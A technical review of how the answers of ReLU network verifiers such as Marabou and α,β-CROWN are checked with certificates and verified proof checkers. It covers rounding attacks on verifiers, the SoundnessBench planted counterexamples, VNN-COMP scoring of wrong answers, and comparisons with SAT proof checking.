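# Checking the answers of ReLU network verifiers: how far verified proof checkers reach

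## What a ReLU network verifier proves, and what its user must trust

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a region. In one of the early cases, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. One desired property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the measurements vary continuously, so no number of simulations can cover every possible input.

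Verifiers are large programs. Most of them compute with rounded numbers, and researchers have caught wrong answers from several. One remedy is to leave the verifier as it is but have it write a certificate, which is data that a second, much smaller program, the proof checker, can use to re-establish the answer. Since 2025 there has been a proof checker with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote it for certificates from one verifier, Marabou, and proved it sound in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover (software in which people write proofs and a machine checks them). However, their theorem starts from constraints that other software has extracted from the network file, and it covers only certificates that don't use one of Marabou's main techniques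 for large problems. The question is how much of the way from network file to running network such a theorem leaves out.

### Networks, properties and queries

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which maps the result z to max(z, 0). The ReLU is active when z ≥ 0 and outputs z; it is inactive when z ≤ 0 and outputs 0. The last layer usually computes weighted sums without applying ReLUs. When every ReLU is known to be active or known to be inactive, the network is a linear function, and verification methods for these networks rely heavily on this.

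Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. On one ACAS Xu network, at the first of their five test points, their verifier found an input with a different label for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025. Each result concerns one point and one radius. Proving robustness at all inputs at once requires two copies of the network in the same problem, and Katz and colleagues managed that only for small networks.

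Robustness and the collision avoidance property have the same general form, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write as follows for a network f, an input condition P and an output condition Q:

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an x such that P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) does not. The query consists of the constraints on such an x: bounds on the inputs, one equation for each weighted sum, one ReLU constraint for each hidden unit, and the negated output condition. For robustness, the negated condition is that at least one other label outscores the expected label.

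If the query has a solution, the answer is SAT (satisfiable), and the solution is a counterexample to the property. If it has none, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the property holds.

### Why UNSAT is the hard answer to check

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, does this routinely. The organisers discard the output that a tool reports and run the input through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks in the ONNX file format (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

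An UNSAT answer gives the competition's organisers nothing they can check by running the network. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that answers SAT must supply a counterexample, and it wins exactly if that counterexample is valid. A false UNSAT answer therefore goes unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in the 2026 edition, addresses this gap by including some problems with deliberately built-in counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. It catches some unsound tools, but it cannot confirm any particular UNSAT answer on a network that somebody wants to use.

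Complexity theory explains the asymmetry. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a query has a solution is NP-complete. The easy half of their proof uses the check just described, since a solution is short and can be tested by running the network once. The opposite question, whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies this as the question that complete verifiers such as Marabou certify. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed that the problem remains coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Unless NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists expect, no certificate format can give every true UNSAT answer a short proof. Some certificates will therefore be very large, though checking them may still be fast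 relative to their size.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, though a sound verifier may still leave a query unsettled. A complete verifier settles every query given enough time, whereas an incomplete one may answer "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, is incomplete. It searches for a counterexample, then computes guaranteed bounds on the output, and reports "unknown" if neither succeeds. Complete verifiers also leave queries unsettled in practice, because they run out of time. On the first of the ACAS Xu properties, Katz and colleagues' verifier finished on 41 networks and timed out on 4.

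An answer based on samples can mislead users, unlike "unknown" or a timeout. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, tries many inputs, estimates the range of the outputs from them, and reports UNSAT if that range excludes a violation. Its developer accurately describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since inputs it did not try may behave differently.

### A network that computes |x|

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show what a proof of UNSAT has to contain. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let

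f₁ = ReLU(x), f₂ = ReLU(−x), y = f₁ + f₂.

For positive x, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0. For negative x, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. So y = |x|, and y never exceeds 1. The property to prove is y < 1.5, and the query consists of the equations above, the bounds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the negated property y ≥ 1.5.

Katz and colleagues work through the same equations with x in [0, 1] and ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. Their procedure answers SAT with x = 0.5, which a reader can confirm in a few seconds. For y ≥ 1.5, there is no such x to check. Trying −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives outputs of at most 1, which suggests that the output stays below 1.5 but doesn't prove it for the points between them.

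The simplest method that does cover all inputs is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so both f₁ and f₂ lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. Every step is sound, but the result, y ≤ 2, does not exclude y ≥ 1.5. The method has lost the information that the two ReLUs share an input. To reach 2, f₁ would need x = 1 and f₂ would need x = −1 at the same moment. An incomplete verifier that used only intervals would answer "unknown" here, although the property is true. (Linear bound propagation, which carries linear functions of the input through the layers instead of plain ranges, loses less.)

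A case split repairs the loss. Either the first ReLU is active, so x ≥ 0, or it is inactive, so x ≤ 0. The same interval arithmetic, applied to each case separately, gives much better bounds:

| Case | x | −x | f₁ | f₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| First ReLU active | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| First ReLU inactive | [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

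In both cases y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. Since the two cases cover every x, the query has no solution and the answer is UNSAT.

The record of this argument is a small proof tree, with the split at the root and a contradiction at each of the two leaves. A checker that receives the tree must confirm that the cases cover every input and that each leaf is contradictory. The verifier's reason for choosing that split doesn't matter to the check. This example is simpler than most in that the first ReLU acts directly on the input, so assuming it is active immediately shortens the input interval. Deep inside a larger network, z ≥ 0 constrains many variables together, and the leaves need stronger reasoning, such as Farkas vectors, which are multipliers that combine linear constraints into an evident contradiction.

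### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers turn this argument into a search called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds on the output for the whole region. If the bounds rule out a violation, it is done. Otherwise, it splits the region in two, usually by assuming a ReLU is active in one half and inactive in the other, and repeats the procedure on each half. It stops when it finds a genuine counterexample or has ruled out a violation in every branch. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. Marabou rules out violations in its branches with linear programming, which handles systems of linear constraints. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex, the older procedure from which Marabou descends, as a form of branch and bound.

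With n ReLUs, the search may need up to 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds usually keep the number far lower, because they often show that a ReLU can only be active, or only inactive, in the current branch, so the search need not split on it. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about a tenth of them, the bounds determined the state of all the others.

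The verifier still made 1,522,384 splits and ran for about 110 hours in total to prove the first property on 41 networks. Each UNSAT result depends on every branch of its search. If the verifier wrongly closes one branch, it may miss a counterexample there.

Rounding makes this a practical worry. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, because exact fractions would have made the procedure at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps of a certain kind, they measured the accumulated error and restored the system of equations from the original if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They said that these safeguards raise confidence but do not guarantee soundness, and they suggested externally checkable proofs as one possible remedy.

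### Verifying the verifier, or checking its answers

The direct way to remove the doubt would be to prove the verifier itself correct. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a proof would have to cover for the verifier Marabou. A preprocessor rewrites and simplifies the query. A separate module offers seven ways of computing bounds. A solver does the case analysis and keeps track of what to undo when it backtracks. Optional modes hand parts of the work to Gurobi, an external commercial optimiser, and a thread manager spreads the search over several processors. Desmartin and colleagues judge direct verification of such a library close to infeasible. Even a completed proof would cover only one version of the code, and developers constantly change the code to make it faster.

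People are also starting to write verifiers with AI coding tools. Vibecheck, which took second place in the 2026 competition, was developed over two months with Claude Code. A correctness proof for each new verifier developed this way seems even less likely than one for Marabou.

Certificates let the user trust a simple checking program instead of the verifier. The verifier may use any heuristic, hardware or shortcut, as long as it produces evidence that the program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea for Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and at the time they knew of no neural network verifier that could support its UNSAT answers this way. The guarantee covers individual answers, not the verifier as a whole. If a bug in the verifier spoils a certificate, a sound checker rejects it, and the user learns that the answer lacks support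 but not that the property is false.

To produce a proof, the verifier has to record the justification for its steps as it runs, so it can't use techniques that leave no usable record. In 2024, Marabou could produce proofs with only some of its features, and parallel solving was not one of them.

Relying on a checker instead of the verifier helps only to the extent that the checker is trustworthy. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that computes in floating point. It is small compared with the verifier, but it has not been proved correct, so it is not a verified checker. A verified checker, such as the one in Imandra, has a machine-checked proof that if it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

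### Five links between a certificate and a running network

That theorem is about a query, but the user wants to know something about a network that flies an aircraft or sorts images. Five links connect the query to the network, and the user must trust whatever has not been proved. In *TorchLean* (2026), for example, which formalises neural networks in the theorem prover Lean, the trusted part is the definition of what the network representation means and the small checker that replays the bounds. "Fully verified" should mean that all five of the following links have proofs.

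1. The translation of the network and property files into the query. A correct proof about the wrong query is worthless. If the translator turned y ≥ 1.5 into y ≥ 15, the answer for the |x| network would still be UNSAT, with a flawless certificate, and it would say nothing about the property. Mistakes of this sort are easy to make. Robustness takes one line of mathematics, but in VNN-LIB, the competition's property language, the same condition for a small image classifier runs to a couple of thousand lines, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the person who writes it must do the negation by hand. They also found that neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX had a formally defined meaning; the ONNX documentation explains the convolution operation in a single sentence. VNN-LIB 2.0, new in the 2026 competition, has a formal grammar and strict typing, which helps with the property file but not with the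 network file.

2. Every inference rule that the certificate uses. The proof for |x| needs only the rule that a ReLU is active or inactive, and the interval rules for sums and ReLUs. Certificates for larger networks use more, including bound lemmas, which deduce a tighter bound on one variable of a ReLU from a bound on another. A single unsound rule is enough to let a false answer through. If a checker accepted a split into z ≥ 0.1 and z ≤ −0.1, it would pass over every input in between. Bound lemmas are the technique missing from the Imandra theorem: Desmartin and colleagues implemented them but left the proof of their soundness to future work.

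3. The checker's arithmetic. Suppose the input interval were [−1, 1 + 10⁻⁹] and the property y ≤ 1. The property is false, if only just. But 32-bit floating point has no number between 1 and about 1.00000012, so a checker that used it would store the upper end of the interval as 1 and could accept a proof. Exact fractions avoid the problem and cost time. Another remedy is to round every bound outward, in the direction that can only make the checker more cautious, and to prove that the program does so everywhere.

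4. The checker as compiled and run. A soundness theorem concerns functions written in the language of a theorem prover. What runs is machine code, produced by a compiler and fed by a parser that reads the certificate from a file. If programmers rewrite the checker in a faster language, the theorem no longer covers the program they use. Imandra can prove and execute the same code, which removes that discrepancy, though the user still relies on Imandra itself and on the machine beneath it.

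5. Agreement between the mathematical network and the one that runs. Most proofs treat weights and values as real numbers. The deployed network rounds after nearly every operation, and the result depends on the order of the additions, which an ONNX file does not fix. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the software may choose different algorithms for the same layer, and that parallel execution can change the results again. The |x| network happens to be immune, because one of its two ReLUs always outputs 0 and the sum needs no rounding. Networks with thousands of arbitrary weights are not so lucky, and the difficulty reaches even the easy SAT answers. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample whose output missed the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴ escaped the penalty but could not refute another tool's UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since their reference run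 is itself a rounded computation. For a proof over the real numbers to carry over, somebody has to bound how far the running network can drift from the ideal one and show that the property holds with at least that much to spare. With y ≤ 1 and a limit of 1.5 the margin is plain to see. An UNSAT answer by itself gives no margin at all.

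## Wrong answers from verifiers, 2020 to 2026

A verifier can give a false UNSAT answer for several reasons, and certificates help more against some than others. A coding error can make the verifier compute something other than what its mathematics prescribes. Rounding inside the verifier can make an answer wrong even when the code is correct. An answer can also be true of the mathematical network but false of the running one, which does its own rounding. A sound proof checker would reject a certificate made invalid by a coding error in the search or by the verifier's rounding. It would correctly accept a certificate whose only fault is a mismatch with the running network, because the checker's theorem is about real numbers.

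Researchers have documented coding errors and mismatches well. Clear cases where rounding inside a verifier caused a wrong answer are rarer, partly because the cause is hard to identify afterwards.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.4 to 100 and stores 100, then adds another 0.4 and stores 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it stores as 101. The exact sum is 100.8, so a condition such as "at most 100.5" is false in exact arithmetic, but true in the first order and false in the second.

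Subtraction can make rounding error much worse. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, working from left to right, 100 + 0.4 − 100 gives 0, while 100 − 100 + 0.4 gives 0.4. The same happens in 32-bit floating point with larger numbers, where 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A ReLU whose weighted sum contains terms like these may output 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition.

Each unit of a realistic network adds up many products, and software libraries order the additions for speed. The verifier adds them in its own order, and often in its own number format.

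### Attacks through rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to use these differences to cause failures deliberately. Their first target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that rewrites the query as a mixed integer linear program. Such a program has linear constraints and restricts some variables to whole numbers, which here record whether each ReLU is active. The optimiser Gurobi then searches the region for the input that gives the expected label its smallest lead over the other labels. If that lead is positive, MIPVerify reports that the network is robust.

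The lead can be positive but arbitrarily small. Gradually dimming an image can take a network from robust to not robust. The smallest lead changes continuously as the image dims, so just before it reaches zero, there are images for which the proof succeeds by a very small margin. Such images exist for any continuous network that is robust somewhere and does not give every input the same label.

Jia and Rinard found wrong answers from MIPVerify by first querying it at different brightness levels, until they had one level at which it reported robustness and another, less than 10⁻⁷ away, at which it did not. Next they used it to produce the worst permitted variation of the dimmed image, where the correct class's lead is nearly zero. Finally they added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that variation, keeping each change that reduced the lead in the software that runs the network.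 Changes this small affect the output erratically. When Jia and Rinard altered a single pixel by up to 10⁻⁶, the output jumped about even though no ReLU had changed state, so rounding alone caused the jumps.

They tried this on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, with 32 images for each. For every image they attacked five implementations of the convolution layers, all available through PyTorch, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases they found an image inside the permitted region that the running network mislabelled, although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. Every implementation failed at least eight times. The one using the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, failed most often, with 32 failures. In 18 cases the random search was unnecessary because the running network already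 mislabelled the image that the verifier had produced.

These results are mainly evidence of a mismatch between the ideal network and the running one. MIPVerify's answers may have been true of the ideal network in all 82 cases, in which case a perfect certificate and checker would have changed nothing. Jia and Rinard also deliberately chose images at the very edge of robustness, so their success rate does not measure how often an ordinary photograph is affected. They did show that someone who controls the input can look for that edge, and that the verifier is a good tool for finding it.

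This version of the attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bound propagation. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the dimmed ones, because its loose bounds act as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard made an attack succeed by designing the network as well as the input, which is a realistic threat when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger. Their network has two outputs. One is a ReLU, u, with its constant set so that its weighted sum never exceeds zero, and the other is fixed at 10⁻⁷. In exact arithmetic u is always 0, so the second output always wins, and CROWN proves this. When the network runs, rounding can push u above 10⁻⁷, which flips the label. The attack worked on all five implementations. An attacker can easily disguise the suspiciously small numbers by adding a layer that multiplies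 both outputs by ten million.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also used the network itself to attack a verifier, MIPVerify. They combined terms of very different sizes so that rounding erased the smaller ones, as in 100 + 0.4 − 100. The robustness MIPVerify computed then differed radically from the network's true robustness. They used this to insert a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes its answers when a chosen pattern appears in the input, and the verifier missed it completely. Adding a very small random perturbation to the weights defeats this construction, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

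This failure is far larger than a lead of 10⁻⁷, so a user cannot dismiss it as a borderline case. It also shows why a safety margin chosen by intuition is a poor defence. For example, someone might verify a network for changes of up to 0.1 and then claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because the network's designer can enlarge the rounding errors at will.

Rounding can also cause wrong answers when no attacker is present. Verifiers that use linear programming close a branch when the solver reports that its constraints have no solution. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) points out that a solver using floating point may report this even when a solution exists. If the missed solution was a counterexample, the final answer is a false UNSAT.

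A verifier that used exact fractions would also have to use them in the steps that turn the network into constraints, and Jia and Rinard thought it more feasible to round every bound outward. PyRAT, which took third place in the 2026 competition, rounds this way, but its developers promise floating-point soundness only for computations on CPUs, not GPUs.

### Planted counterexamples

The methods behind modern verifiers are usually sound in theory. *DelBugV* (2023) attributes wrong results to implementation mistakes and presents a tool that shrinks a bug-triggering query until programmers can find the cause. Somebody must notice that an answer is wrong before using such a tool, and this is hard when the answer is UNSAT.

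Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *SoundnessBench* by building networks with known counterexamples. For each network they generated random inputs with random labels, and for half of the inputs they picked a nearby point, close to the edge of the permitted region, as the counterexample. They then trained the network to give the wrong label at these points and to resist the usual attacks everywhere else in the regions, two aims that conflict. They kept the margin of the wrong label narrow, because a wide one would make the points easy to find.

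After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each region with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and with a second suite of attacks. They discarded every planted counterexample in a region where an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted in 26 networks. The planted points are well hidden, and in two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, they lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from inputs with the correct label, inside regions with a radius of 0.5 and 0.2.

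They ran four verifiers on these problems, with 100 seconds for each. Any UNSAT answer would be false, and three of the four gave some. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN answered UNSAT nine times when it split on the states of the ReLUs and six times when it split the input region. NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound verifier, did so nine and three times, respectively. The version of Marabou from the 2023 competition answered UNSAT on all ten problems for a network with a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU, and on 19 of the 20 problems for two vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false UNSAT answers, though neither could handle the transformers.

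Zhou and colleagues traced the first two failures to a single mistake in auto_LiRPA, the library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. The affected networks contain an average pooling layer, which slides a small window over its input and outputs the average at each position. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. In these networks it did not, so the library returned unsound bounds without a warning. The mistake did not involve rounding, and these were ordinary ReLU networks, since an average is a weighted sum. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

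A certificate would have exposed this bug, unless the translation of the network file into the query also relied on the same assumption.

The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with one of Gurobi's solving engines.

No verifier gave a false UNSAT answer on the 16 networks that use only fully connected layers, ordinary convolutions and ReLUs, in which Zhou and colleagues had planted 137 counterexamples. This is some reassurance about the most heavily used code, but the test is limited because a run that times out cannot expose a bug, and the verifiers left many properties unsettled, even among those with no planted counterexample. On the networks with one convolution layer, for example, the best verifier proved fewer than half of such properties.

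A user might well have checked α,β-CROWN's answer against NeuralSAT, which would have given the same answer because the two tools shared a library. Shared components are still common. SuperSimple, the minimal entrant of 2026, also builds on auto_LiRPA, and six of the thirteen tools in that year's competition list Gurobi as a required or optional component.

### Comparing runs with bounds

As a verifier works, it computes a range for each unit of the network. A tester can also run the network on sample inputs from the region and check whether the units' actual values stay within those ranges. One value outside its range proves that the bounds are unsound. This test needs neither a planted counterexample nor a second verifier.

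In the |x| network, suppose a coding error gave the second ReLU, f₂ = ReLU(−x), the range [0, 0] instead of [0, 1]. The verifier would then compute a range of [0, 1] for y and answer UNSAT to the query y ≥ 1.5. That answer is correct, so no counterexample could reveal the error. But evaluating the network at x = −1 would reveal it before it caused a wrong answer, because the second ReLU outputs 1, which is outside [0, 0].

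Liu and Sui published a method of this kind in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that entered the 2026 competition, includes it. The method can find faults but cannot show that there are none, because a range that is slightly too narrow, and fails only at rare inputs, will pass unless one of those inputs is sampled. ACT received ten penalties in the competition, three of them on the ACAS Xu networks.

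### What the competitions counted

VNN-COMP produces the largest public record of wrong answers. Its organisers publish the number of each tool's results that they judged incorrect. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report a problem they had not noticed in earlier years: the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property outright on the organisers' machine, then also accepting those that missed violating it by no more than 10⁻⁶. The table gives the counts for the main track of each year, including both counts for 2025.

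| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts combine false UNSAT answers with SAT answers whose counterexample was missing or invalid, and the organisers do not publish the two separately. Agate's 955 in 2026 are probably almost all of the second kind, which is harmless. Its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples, and the tool got no credit for any SAT answer in the competition. Without Agate, the total for 2026 falls from 1,135 to 180.

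Most of those 180 penalties come from safeNLP, whose networks classify sentences and have only 128 ReLUs each. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties there and nnenum 54. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems and still finished with −3,270 points. So verifiers can give incorrect results even on networks well within their capacity. Comparing one year with the next is risky, though. The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, and if that entry is up to date, the rise in its penalties from 5 to 94 must come from the problems and the checking rules.

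The two columns for 2025 show that allowing the tolerance in the sixth decimal place raised the total number of errors from 62 to 495. For each tool, the rise equals the fall in its number of credited UNSAT answers, so the 433 additional errors were all UNSAT answers that had counted as correct under the stricter test. SobolBox, which infers its UNSAT answers from samples, accounts for 382 of them.

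Neither column gives the true number of errors. The 433 may include correct answers. For example, the |x| network satisfies the property y < 1.0000005, since y never exceeds 1. But at x = 1 the output is only half a millionth short of a violation, so the looser test would count x = 1 as a counterexample, and a verifier that had correctly answered UNSAT would lose 150 points. Under the stricter test, a false UNSAT answer can keep its points, because rounding on the organisers' machine may hide the violation at a genuine counterexample.

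### The rules of 2026

For 2026 the organisers kept the scores of 10 and −150 points but tightened the test for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem. With the property y < 1.0000005, one tool could prove the original statement while another submitted x = 1 as a counterexample to the relaxed one, and the organisers might have had to accept both answers.

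The new rules require the submitted input to lie exactly within the permitted region. A tool that correctly answers UNSAT no longer loses 150 points when another tool submits an input whose output is a near miss, off by up to 10⁻⁴. The tool that submitted the input is not penalized either, so opposite answers to the same problem can still both stand.

The organisers also fixed the version of ONNX Runtime and ran it on an ordinary processor, so the verdicts are reproducible but still depend on rounding.

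### An UNSAT answer that nobody refutes

The organisers credit an UNSAT answer unless another verifier that entered the same set of problems finds a counterexample in time. They do this even where the correct answer is available. For example, SAT ReLU is a set of 100 problems made from logical formulas, and its answers are known by construction, half SAT and half UNSAT. Ladner and colleagues still only list using known answers as the ground truth as an idea for future competitions.

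The scoring can reward a tool for guessing UNSAT on a problem it cannot settle. Answering "unknown" scores nothing, while answering UNSAT gains points on average as long as the chance that a rival refutes the answer is below 1 in 16, since fifteen credited answers make up for one penalty. That chance may be much smaller than the chance that the answer is false.

SobolBox openly does without proofs. In 2026 the organisers credited it with 204 UNSAT answers and penalised it twice. It earned full marks on two sets of problems, level with the best verifiers. Most of its credited answers were no doubt true, and other tools proved many of the same properties. But on a set of image-generating networks it received credit for nine UNSAT answers, and no other tool received credit for more than eight. At least one of the nine therefore concerned a property that the winner, α,β-CROWN, had not proved,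 and SobolBox earned the points for it by sampling.

The vision transformer problems are a more troubling case. The α,β-CROWN team introduced them in 2023, after removing every image for which a standard attack had found a counterexample. That year Marabou answered UNSAT on all of them. No other participant found a counterexample, and Marabou's results turned out to be unsound only later. In 2026 ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 problems, within the limit of 100 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and Vibecheck, the overall runner-up, proved 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received no penalty and got the highest score for the set.

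ACT may have a better method for transformers, but there is reason to doubt it. On a set of large ReLU networks for image classification, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The competition cannot settle the question. The proposers of the transformer problems warn that their set may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. The 2026 edition of SoundnessBench contains no transformers, and ACT did not enter it.

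SoundnessBench did produce nine penalties in 2026, eight for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the problems.

If each UNSAT answer came with a certificate that others could check, catching wrong answers would not depend on the number of rival tools. The 2025 and 2026 rules did not require certificates or award points for them. In the 2026 main track, the organisers credited 13,202 UNSAT answers across all thirteen tools without requiring any. Both years' reports mention compulsory UNSAT proofs only as a longer-term goal, although competitions for Boolean satisfiability solvers have required them for years.

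## 2022: the first certificates, from the verifier Marabou

### Earlier proof checkers

The idea of attaching a proof to something untrusted comes from computer security. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) described how an operating system's kernel, its most privileged program, could run untrusted code without slowing it down with constant safety checks. The code's supplier provides a formal proof that the code uses only the memory it is allowed to use, and the kernel checks this proof once, before loading the code. Necula and Lee called this proof-carrying code and tried it on packet filters, small programs that pick out certain network traffic. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed.

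Finding such a proof can be hard, but checking one is mechanical. Necula explained a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver has to trust only the soundness of the safety rules and the simple program that checks proofs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system that needs only fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code.

In Necula's scheme, the receiver also works out from the machine code itself what the proof must establish, so an attacker gains nothing by attaching a valid proof of some other statement. Marabou's certificates lack this protection because they start from a query that unverified code extracted from the network file.

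SAT solvers offer a closer model. They look for true and false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several alternatives to hold. To prove that no solution exists (UNSAT), the solver writes out further clauses. Adding any of them must not turn a formula that has a solution into one that has none. The last clause is empty, so nothing can satisfy it. The SAT Competition has required such proofs in its UNSAT tracks since 2013 and extended the rule to everyone in its Main track in 2020, according to its *Certified UNSAT* (2020). One incorrect proof disqualifies a solver under the 2026 rules, published in the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*.

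The organisers stopped accepting resolution proofs, an older format, because entrants found them too complicated to produce and too large to store.

Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, argue that a checker deserves more trust than a solver partly because it is much easier to write and audit. Researchers had also proved the algorithms of several checkers correct, but three steps between the algorithm and a running program remained unverified: generating source code from the algorithm, adding code to read files, and compiling the result. Tan and colleagues verified all three steps for their checker, cake_lpr, and the 2020 competition used it to validate UNSAT answers.

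For 2026, the SAT Competition's *Output Format* page lists four sets of verified checking tools, including CakePB. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) gives CakePB's theorem in full. According to the theorem, if the compiled program prints its success message, the input file contains a formula with no solution. The theorem assumes that the processor and file system are set up correctly. If the program runs out of memory, it reports an error instead of a wrong answer. CakePB accepts only very explicit proofs, so an unverified program called VeriPB first fills in the details. A bug in VeriPB cannot lead to a false acceptance, because CakePB checks the expanded proof against the original formula.

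Unlike a checker for neural networks, a SAT checker reads the formula directly from its input file and never has to handle rounding, because its variables take only two values.

### The query as a matrix

Isac and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in 2022 by making Marabou record a certificate as it searches. Within each branch of its search, Marabou solves a linear program, so most of a certificate concerns linear equations and bounds. They write these as

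A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.

V is the list of all variables in the query. The matrix A, called the tableau, has one row for each equation and one column for each variable, and l and u hold the variables' lower and upper bounds. An extra variable whose two bounds are equal replaces any constant in an equation. The ReLU constraints are kept separate from this system because no linear equation can express them.

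Each ReLU has an input z, the weighted sum, and an output f. Current versions of Marabou add a third variable, aux = f − z, which is never negative because f ≥ z. When the ReLU is active, aux is 0, and when it is inactive, f is 0. Marabou can therefore split cases just by changing bounds. It sets z ≥ 0 and aux ≤ 0 in the active branch, and z ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 in the inactive one.

The 2022 paper added the equation f = z to the matrix in every active branch instead of using this variable. Wu and colleagues explain that adding an equation forces Marabou to recompute the tableau from scratch, and that avoiding this cut the running time of its linear solver by more than half. Not adding equations also simplifies certificates, because the matrix stays the same throughout the proof tree.

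For the network that computes |x|, call the inputs of the two ReLUs z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. The query asks whether y = f₁ + f₂ can reach 1.5. It has five equations, E1 to E5, in eight variables:

| | x | z₁ | z₂ | f₁ | f₂ | aux₁ | aux₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| E4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
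| E5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
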